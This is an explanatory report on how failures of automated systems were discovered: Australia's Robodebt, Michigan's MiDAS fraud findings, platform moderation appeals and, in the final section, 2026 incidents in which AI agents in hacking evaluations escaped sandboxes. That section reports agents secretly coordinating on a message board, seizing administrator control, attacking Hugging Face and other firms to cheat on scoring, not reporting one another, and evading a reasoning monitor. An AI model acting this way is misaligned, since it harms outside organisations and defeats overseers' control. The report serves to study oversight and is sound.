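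The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the departments set up systems to bring significant rulings to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also recommended that officials either finalize draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. Kyrou argues that a bill then before Parliament, which required publication and made the new tribunal report systemic problems to ministers, would have led the tribunal to act by March 2017 had it been law. The bill would have made the rulings harder to hide, but ministers who defended the scheme in the press that January might have resisted a published ruling too.

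### How the Ombudsman's inquiry prolonged the scheme

The Ombudsman began investigating in early 2017 and asked about the scheme's legality. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice and supplied only a new opinion, written that January, which defended averaging as a last resort. When the Ombudsman pressed for the earlier advice, officials handed it over but said, falsely according to the commission, that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns.

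In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported technical problems with Robodebt but was satisfied that it raised accurate debts from the information available. For the next two years ministers and officials cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, which made later complaints easier to dismiss.

The department also cited a reassuring figure, that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 ended in a debt. Critics took the remaining 20% as the error rate. Both interpretations were valid only if the final debts were correct. A letter that led to a false debt based on averaged income counted among the 80%, so raising more false debts would have made the figure look better.

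Staff saw the errors and reported them. One compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with supervisors in early 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017. Another employee told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already provided, according to an account reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department publicly called the claims incorrect but privately added a manual step before each averaged debt. Putting a person back into the process did not help much, because the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of its debt calculations over the next three financial years.

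Two people who sued in the Federal Court in 2019 ended the practice. Five days after Madeleine Masterton filed her case in February, Human Services recalculated her debt, and it later reduced the debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In March, government solicitors advised that the argument for averaging income was weak and that the department should consult the Solicitor-General. Preparing the request took five months. The opinion arrived on September 24, the minister learned of it on October 29, and the public announcement came three weeks later. The government then settled with the other applicant, Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaged income data could not establish her debt.

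The lawyers who wrote the 2014 advice would have found little new in the Solicitor-General's reasoning. The lawsuits mattered because a judge could rule publicly on averaging, and the government would have had to obey the ruling.

### How many people, and how much money?

Published counts of Robodebt's victims range from under 100,000 to more than half a million because they measure different things. The figure of 866,857 planned reviews counts mismatches in tax records, not people or debts. By January 27, 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. After the scheme ended, the government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people who had repaid debts based wholly or partly on averaging. News reports round these figures to more than $750 million and almost 400,000 people.

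The government also wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. It is unclear from the commission's wording whether that total includes the refunded money, so adding the two sums could count some money twice. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese welcomed the report, he spoke of more than 500,000 victims but did not define the term (Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*), so the number may include people who received a debt but had not paid any of it.

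The count from January 2017 is an incomplete baseline because it leaves out debts from the manual program that preceded the online system. But the gap between 99,404 and 381,000 still suggests that much of the harm came after the press had exposed the fault.

The scheme also failed at its goal of saving money. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion but achieved about $406 million. Running the scheme and winding it up cost about $971 million, for a net loss of $565 million.

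The commission had sealed the chapter of its report that referred individuals for investigation. The government released it nearly two and a half years later, once the investigations were over. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services while the Cabinet submission was being prepared in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption body cleared the other four, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as minister and later became prime minister. It referred no one for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

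As with the concealment at AXA Rosenberg, both findings concern the flow of information to people who could have stopped the harm.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, a system that looked for claims in which the worker's information did not match the employer's. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software then flagged the claim, sent a questionnaire, reached a decision using a logic tree, issued a notice of fraud and began collecting the money. A person could carry out any of these steps except generating the questionnaire, but often nobody did. One aim of the system was to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the agency's staff.

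The accused had to prove their innocence, and many did not know about the accusation. The Associated Press (2017) reported on a lawsuit alleging that MiDAS sent questions to online accounts that people never saw. *Automated Stategraft* (Kohl) adds that MiDAS reviewed claims dating back to 2007 and sent decisions to old addresses. A person who did not appeal within 30 days lost the right to a hearing on the facts. A federal court later found, in a ruling published by FindLaw, that the forms did not adequately tell people they were accused of fraud, so even those who received them could miss the accusation.

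The penalty was four times the disputed sum, on top of repayment. Someone with $10,000 in disputed benefits could owe $50,000 before interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

Managers had signals from the start, but they could read some of them as good news. Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold and that the agency's income from penalties grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. Either better fraud detection or false accusations could have produced these increases. The agency declared MiDAS a success. The backlog of appeals waiting for a judge was a less favorable signal. It passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), but it had begun to grow before MiDAS started, so the software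 was not the only cause.

By July 2015, lawyers for the unemployed were talking publicly of "robo-fraud" (Michigan Public, 2015). The agency stopped making purely automated findings on August 7, according to Government Technology. The agency's later statements support that date, though Charette puts the change in September. Kohl quotes the system's vendor as saying that officials asked to turn it off only when it became a big enough issue in the newspapers.

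The agency then re-examined its decisions in stages:

| Results announced | Computer decided alone | Staff also took part |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Reversed 20,965 of 22,427 (93%) | Not yet reviewed |
| May 2017 | No new result | Reversed 6,872 of 14,454 (47.5%) |
| August 2017, final | Reversed 85% of 40,195 | Reversed 44% of 22,589 |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the December figures, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gave the exact counts. The known total was then 53,633 fraud cases, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had re-examined only those the computer had decided alone. The May figures come from the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which covers the roughly 28,000 cases in which the computer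 had identified the suspect but staff had played some part. The final figures come from the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Neither agency announcement explains why the total had grown or why the split between the groups had shifted.

Kohl applies the 93% figure to all of the roughly 60,000 cases, but the final review does not support this. The review's percentages imply about 44,000 reversals out of 62,784 cases, or 70%. The total excludes 4,955 cases that people had already resolved by appealing.

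People whose fraud findings were reversed sometimes still owed money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. A finding of fraud multiplies the bill by five, but a program that compares wage records has no direct evidence of intent.

Michigan's agency made one of the same errors as Robodebt. In 72% of the reversals announced in May 2017, it had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that the person had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. Staff had taken part in these cases but had not caught the mistake. The reversal rate was lower in this group, perhaps because staff removed some errors or because investigators received a different kind of case.

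Michigan could have discovered its problem in late 2013 by drawing ten computer-only decisions at random and examining them as thoroughly as the later review did. At a reversal rate of 85%, the chance of finding fewer than five wrong ones is about one in 700. Rare errors can take a long time to find by sampling, but that delay hardly applies to a system that is wrong most of the time. Yet the 93% figure became public only in December 2016, more than three years after the launch and 16 months after the automated findings had stopped.

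It is harder to say what Michigan's managers knew than what Australia's managers knew, because no inquiry has published the Michigan managers' internal correspondence in comparable detail. Charette reports that the agency defended MiDAS against internal warnings, and Kohl argues that the state was aware of what the program was doing. Both claims suggest that the state first failed to measure the program's errors and then failed to act on them, but neither shows when anyone with authority first recognized that most of the findings were wrong.

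Repairing the harm took far longer than the failure lasted. In January 2017 a federal judge ordered the state to stop collecting money in these cases until staff had individually reviewed and affirmed them. By August the agency was refunding $20.8 million. In January 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings ended, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). Kohl writes that the agency was still taking wages from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline.

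### Later cases in Australia and Britain

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is an automated system that penalizes unemployed people for missing appointments and other duties, up to canceling their payments. A 2022 change in the law gave decision-makers discretion to consider a person's circumstances before canceling. The automated process did not provide for this discretion, and payments were canceled unlawfully from April 2022 until July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman published this finding in August 2025. Robodebt, whose software also applied a rule that did not match the law, had ended less than two years before these cancellations began.

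In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for families who appeared from travel records to have left the country for good. The records often missed the journey home. Families in Northern Ireland, for example, could fly out of Belfast and return through Dublin without leaving a British record of their return. Parents noticed when the payments stopped, and by October their accounts in the press had exposed the fault. HMRC apologized and changed its checks. The response was quicker than in Robodebt, but once again people had to prove that the data was wrong, and HMRC had stopped their money before they could.

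## Why do platforms correct wrong removals one at a time?

When a social media platform wrongly removes a post, the user can usually appeal and, if the appeal succeeds, get the post back. But the software may go on removing identical posts from other people, much as Australia's Department of Human Services corrected the debts of people who won at the tribunal and kept averaging everyone else's income. Platforms decide millions of appeals a year, and a handful of successful ones against the same automated rule can be enough to show that it is wrong.

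### How one mistake removes many posts

Platforms automate moderation mainly with classifiers and matching banks. A classifier is a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. The platform removes posts that score above a threshold and may send less certain cases to a person. A matching bank is a list of images or videos that people have already judged. Software converts each item into a string of data, called a hash, and looks for posts that match it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can set a bank to delete the matches, cover them with a warning or leave them alone. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search posts already on the platform.

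A reviewer's mistake about one post affects one person, but if the image also goes into a bank used to delete matching posts, everyone who shares it can lose theirs. For some banks, Meta therefore requires two reviewers to agree before an item is added. If each reviewer wrongly condemned one harmless image in 20 and their mistakes were independent, both would condemn only one in 400. But two people with the same training may make the same mistake, so the real protection is weaker.

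The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, examined a failure of this safeguard in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a comment with a cartoon version of the national police crest, showing three officers beating a figure on the ground with batons. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the comment because the cartoon matched an image that a reviewer had mistakenly added to a bank of images linked to criminal organizations. The comment had been viewed three times, and nobody had reported it.

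The user appealed. Meta kept the comment down but changed its reason, citing its policy on inciting violence instead of its policy on dangerous organizations. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong. In all, 215 people appealed against removals of the cartoon, and 210 of them (98%) won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank. Meta took it out only after the Board selected the case, about a month after the user's comment was removed. It then restored the remaining posts and canceled the penalties that had come with the removals.

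Meta knew how many posts the listing had removed but barred the Board from publishing the number, arguing that it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. On YouTube in 2020, users appealed fewer than 3% of video removals. At that rate, 215 appeals would mean more than 7,000 removals, although Facebook users may have appealed more or less often.

### Counting reversals by their cause

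A reviewer handling an appeal decides whether one post breaks the rules. The reviewer may not know that a listing in a bank of banned images caused the removal, or that a colleague restored the same image the day before. To find a bad listing or classifier, the platform has to record which one caused each removal and count the successful appeals against it.

Suppose a platform re-examines a listing whenever at least five of its first six appeals succeed. To see how often this would raise a false alarm, assume that 30% of appeals succeed even when the listing is correct. That is the average for all the decisions that users have appealed to platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). It is probably too high for correct listings, because the average includes many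 wrong decisions. The chance that a correct listing sets off the trigger is then

6 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7 + 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.011,

or about one in 90, and each false alarm costs only a second look at one image. For a listing with the cartoon's success rate of 98%, the same calculation gives 99%. The trigger would almost certainly have flagged the cartoon after six appeals, and the platform did not need the other 209 to know that something was wrong. Users could not abuse the trigger by flooding the platform with appeals, because only appeals that reviewers uphold count toward it.

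Some harm would still occur before enough appeals accumulated. If people appeal 3% of removals, it takes about 200 removals to produce six appeals. Users choose whether to appeal, so a platform learns slowly about mistakes that affect people who seldom do.

Meta had an alarm that counted successful appeals. Around the time Meta removed the user's comment, the removals and successful appeals set off an alert to an engineering team. A month later nobody had reviewed the listing, and no rule had paused it in the meantime. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people who judge content.

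Meta's response in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that more of its teams were expected to adopt. It pauses a group of matching posts for another human review after a small number of successful appeals, provided the ratio of successes to failures is reasonable. Staff remove items with high appeal rates from some established banks within 48 hours. Meta did not promise a common deadline, because different teams run the banks under different rules.

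Meta also declined to publish error rates for its banks, arguing that they would mislead because a later step in moderation may correct an earlier mistake. For the cartoon, that step was the appeal, which helped 210 people but left the listing in place.

### A blocked hashtag and a wider net

A wrong listing can come to light much sooner if its effect is public. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, Meta hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results. Many people were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, which Israeli police had entered on May 7. BSR, a consultancy that later reviewed Meta's conduct for the company, found that an outsourced worker had mistakenly added the hashtag to a blocklist after taking terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group.

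Users reported the block on May 11, and Meta explained the error the next day. BSR does not say when the hashtag was added to the blocklist, so it is unclear how long the error took to discover. But anyone who searched for the hashtag could see the problem, and one correction to the blocklist would fix it for everyone.

Wrong removals of individual posts during the same crisis did more lasting damage. They left "strikes" on people's accounts, which could make the accounts harder to find or push their posts down in other users' feeds. Meta told users when their accounts were made harder to find but not when their posts were pushed down, so some could not have known they had anything to complain about. The strikes stayed on the accounts of people who had not appealed. BSR recommended that Meta's own staff approve blocklist additions by contractors, and that a team measure wrong removals systematically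 during a crisis.

When the pandemic sent many reviewers home in 2020, YouTube could either remove fewer videos or let software remove them without human review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose the second option and accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety. It knew in advance that the software would remove more harmless videos. In normal times, reviewers cleared millions of videos each quarter that the software had flagged.

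From April to June 2020, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter. Software first detected 95% of them, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times the earlier figure. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. YouTube had assigned extra staff to appeals and mostly withheld strikes when no person had reviewed the removal, so the mistakes did less harm to the people affected.

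The reinstated videos, 1.4% of all removals, give only a lower limit on the errors. If the removals that nobody appealed had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, the error rate would have been 50%, or 5.7 million videos. The true rate was probably well below that, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but YouTube could not have narrowed the range without rechecking a random sample of removals.

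### When nobody has a reason to appeal

Appeals help even less when a platform fails to hold back harmful posts. The people who wrote them are unlikely to complain, and other users cannot see how the platform ranks what they read.

In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, according to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). The ranking software was supposed to push down posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading misinformation, but it was distributing them instead, raising their views by as much as 30%. It also failed to push down probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

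The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times until they fixed the bug on March 11, 2022. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Once it did, the company's own measurements revealed the problem, but the engineers took another five months to fix it.

The internal report estimated that up to half of all News Feed views had been exposed to potential risks. Meta confirmed the incident but reported five small, temporary increases in its internal metrics and no meaningful long-term effect. Both accounts may be accurate, because a view exposed to a potential risk did not necessarily contain a harmful post. Outsiders could not check either account, and the public learned of the fault only because someone gave the report to a journalist.

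### A small share of a vast volume

Platforms point out that their errors are a tiny share of what they handle. Meta estimated in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of the posts on Facebook and Instagram. But about one in ten of its removals was a mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision (the share of removals that were correct) of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026. Meta estimates precision by having people relabel samples of removed posts, a method it describes in *Precision*.

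The argument has some force, because nobody can judge hundreds of billions of posts a quarter without mistakes, and a platform can always make fewer wrong removals by removing less. Social Media Today raised this point about Meta's improved figures, noting that Meta's software was also catching less bullying before users reported it.

But a platform can have a low average error rate without finding its faults. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025. At an error rate of one in ten, that implies roughly 365 million removals in total. A listing that wrongly removed 7,000 posts would lower precision by about 0.002 percentage points, which is far too small a change to detect in any practical sample. The mistakes would be obvious immediately if the platform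 counted them by listing.

An average can also hide larger faults. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for a "very brief period" in late 2025, but doesn't give the dates or the number of people affected.

TikTok's accuracy rate for automated removals is a poor guide to how often it reverses its decisions. It removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them automatically, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions, according to Global Dating Insights. That implies about 2.5 million wrong removals. Yet in the same six months, TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of about 15.4 million EU complaints, or about 7.1 million cases, according to Maynard's tally of company reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The figures need not conflict, because users can also complain about suspended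 accounts and posts that TikTok made harder to find.

Under the Digital Services Act, a user who loses an appeal to the platform can go to an outside dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, published its results in a *Transparency Report* (2026).

| Who decided | Period | Cases decided | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms (European Commission) | About two years to February 2026 | 165 million | 30% |
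| Platforms that disclosed outcomes (Maynard) | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| All outside dispute bodies (Maynard) | July–December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Of these, removed posts | Same | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Of these, suspended accounts | Same | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

People choose which decisions to contest, so none of these percentages is an error rate for moderation as a whole. The 85.5% for all dispute bodies may also reflect missing evidence more than bad decisions. When a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user by default, and it did so in 72% of its decisions. Including these defaults, users won 88% of its cases. The rulings are not binding, and Appeals Centre Europe often doesn't learn whether a platform has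 followed them.

### Suspended accounts

Evidence is scarcest for suspended accounts, where a mistake can make someone lose a business. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms sent it the content it needed to judge fewer than 150 of them. Disputes over the removal of whole Pages or Groups were only 1% of its eligible cases, so it published no separate results for them.

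In March 2026 Meta announced that it would give AI a larger role in judging accounts and handling appeals. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes a couple who lost accounts with nearly a million followers that month and lost their appeal a week later. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the press asked about. Even if the new tools are more accurate, an automated appeal may repeat the original mistake when both decisions rely on similar software.

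Some users got their accounts back only after journalists became involved. The head of a Juneteenth group, whose accounts hackers had seized, sent identity documents and complained to a regulator without success until The New York Times intervened. *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (Wells, 2026) reported that Meta restored a series of accounts belonging to LGBTQ+ venues, publications and community figures in September 2026. A month later, the suspension of an account belonging to No Kings, a US protest movement, made headlines. Critics quoted in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) accuse Meta of censorship because the bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. Counting reversals by cause could help show whether one faulty rule was behind these cases.

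The Oversight Board decided its first case about a disabled account in June 2026, after receiving more than 750 public comments, according to SMEX, a digital rights group. The board upheld the ban, but in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* it criticized the unclear line between "severe" violations, which earn strikes, and "egregious" ones, which get an account disabled immediately.

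Outsiders cannot yet count how many wrong removals share a cause. The EU requires platforms to file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision in a public database, and the eight largest social media platforms filed 630 million in the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found late or inconsistent data from all eight in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. At X, the median statement arrived 31 days after the decision. Even a statement filed on time does not identify the post, so a researcher could not tell that thousands of removals involved the same cartoon. The platforms' summary reports do include reversals, but Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* lists breakdowns by type of content, country and month, not by the listing or classifier that caused the removal.

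## How did AI companies discover what their agents had done?

A company that runs AI agents can keep a transcript of every command the agents run and every website they use. To decide what safeguards a model needs, companies use capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer.

Companies evaluate agents' hacking abilities in a sandbox, a group of computers that should have no open connection to the internet, and switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking. In 2026, agents at two companies reached the internet during such evaluations and broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI took nine days to recognize that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took three to four months to discover one break-in and at least six months to discover another.

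### OpenAI's warnings before the attack

In May 2026, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, although OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. The notes grew into a message board. The dates below come from a technical report OpenAI published that August and are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
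|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission. An internal team observes some of this and an agent using the message board | Training continues |
| June 27 | A security tool flags agents scanning the internal network. Responders trace the activity to a hacking evaluation and find the message board | On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Agents overload the package store and it fails. Responders find that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI opens a security incident, rebuilds the store and closes the route the agents had used |
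| July 7 | | OpenAI restarts its hacking evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI does not notice |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not notice |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI agent system | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| July 19 | A security tool flags unusual activity on internal accounts | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluations five and a half hours later |
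| July 20 | Hugging Face tells OpenAI that it has already revoked some of the credentials OpenAI found | OpenAI recognizes that its agents were probably behind the attack |

On June 27 the responders already had much of the information they needed. They knew agents in a hacking evaluation were exchanging messages and using the package store to reach further into the network. OpenAI has not explained why its on-call staff saw no need to stop. They may have taken the activity for part of the test, since a hacking evaluation is likely to set off alarms meant for hackers.

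OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that when the package store failed a week later, the leaders of the response did not know how important the message board was. The June 27 responders and another team in late May had already seen it. Because the leaders lacked that information, the repairs addressed weaknesses in one program but not the agents' cooperation to get around their limits. Agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild.

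Stopping the evaluation on June 27 might therefore have achieved little by itself. OpenAI paused evaluations in early July but restarted them without understanding what the agents had been doing.

Inaction after the May observation may have had a more lasting effect, because stopping a later evaluation could not undo what a model had already learned in training. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on June 11, about two weeks after the internal team's observation, and that model could read the messages earlier agents had left. OpenAI later examined a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack and found that agents had increasingly shared data with one another without permission.

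### Nine, 23 or 55 days

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, nine days after the break-in began. It had earlier warning from the first observation, 46 days before the break-in, and from the June alert, 14 days before. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

Even the nine days depended on some luck. The alert on July 19 came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already revoked two during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

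Until then, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face knew about the break-in and had reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a swarm of agents that appeared to use security research software and had moved through its systems over a weekend. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks that same weekend. It had the agents' transcripts but did not know that they recorded an attack on another company, and it first contacted Hugging Face only as a possible victim.

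In its first public account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. It did not mention the warnings from May and June, which became public in August.

On July 19, staff also responded more slowly than the agents acted. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, about 5 a.m. on a Sunday at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Staff began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. The June alert, the July outage and the start of the break-in all fell on Saturdays. OpenAI has not said whether weekend staffing was a factor, but Hugging Face changed its own alerts after the attack so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day of the week.

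Shutting down the evaluation did not immediately stop every copy of the model. Staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work using that family of models, but they found another version still running on July 29.

OpenAI already had automated monitors that scan what models write while reasoning. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack. Staff can also receive a correct warning and let the activity continue, as happened with the June alert. OpenAI has tried to address this with a rule for pausing after severe alerts.

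Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within five days. Its software used a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of those alerts revealed the break-in. The company then used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work it says would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

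### What the outside investigators could see

After the attack, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI would score their tests, so that they could cheat without failing.

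Many transcripts contained clear signs of trouble. Agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some called it unethical and declined to take part. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did. Organizations cannot count on agents to report each other, but they can search transcripts for what agents write about their own conduct.

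OpenAI's earlier results also suggested where to look. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and agents facing an impossible task were especially likely to look for ways to cheat. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a task from that group was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Reviewers who began with the unsolved tasks would have had a much better chance of finding the message board than those who picked transcripts at random.

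METR's findings are more useful for understanding the agents than for judging OpenAI's oversight. The terms of the review limited it to June 26 through July 13 and excluded OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repair plans. The investigators therefore did not examine what happened to the May observation or why staff let the evaluation continue on June 27. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but the public account of those decisions comes from OpenAI itself.

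The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300.

Many of those transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it left a large amount of data out of one draft chart. It also described an agent's plainly deceptive act in misleadingly mild terms. METR saw no evidence that the model had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had.

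### What Anthropic found in its own files

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to check whether its own agents had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search began on July 23, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations that day. By the next day it had found three incidents, each involving a break-in at a different organization. The earliest had happened in April, between 85 and 114 days before.

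In the most serious case, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another case, it published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems ran the software in about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. The library's automatic checks then removed the software, but nobody at Anthropic knew that Claude had put it there.

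Anthropic told the affected organizations on July 27, though it could reach only two of the three at first. Neither had noticed anything. Unlike a person who receives a false debt notice, a company may never find out that someone has copied its data.

Irregular, an outside company, built the environment for the evaluations. Through a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were connected to the internet, although Claude was told they were not. Because the machines were supposed to be offline, any contact with an outside address should have raised an alarm. Detection was less simple in OpenAI's case, because its package store had a legitimate reason to fetch files from the internet. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand or watching the logs during the evaluations would have revealed the problem sooner.

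The three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen transcripts a week and recognized every break-in would take an average of nine years to find the first. Anthropic's search took two days because AI could check every run for a particular kind of event.

But the search missed a set of transcripts. In August, while collecting records for METR to examine, Anthropic found more runs with internet access, including a fourth break-in from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had gone unnoticed for six to eight months. Anthropic says the search missed these transcripts because it relied on an AI agent, which the company used because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

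Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from many evaluations unrelated to hacking. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four incidents again is only modest evidence that the wider search was thorough. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about once in 16 attempts, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Some kinds of incident may also be harder for an AI reviewer to recognize. Anthropic tested new monitors of Claude's written reasoning on the three incidents from July. The monitors caught two but missed the one with the malicious software, because Claude's reasoning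 led them to conclude that the whole episode was a simulation.

Anthropic also checked recent internal evaluations for faults in its own sandboxes. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports several configuration errors that models had used, none of which led to a break-in outside the sandbox. The company has introduced a program that blocks attempted escapes and alerts a person.

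### When the first explanation was wrong

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures in the model's values or judgment. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, and in its written reasoning Claude repeatedly treated the real systems as part of an exercise. The obvious remedy was to fix the connections and give clearer instructions.

In September, Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation. It now thinks Claude interpreted the evidence in a way that favored continuing and was reckless in pursuing its task. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

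The new explanation came partly from experiments. Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the malicious software, at points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but they did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unmistakable, at which point it stopped.

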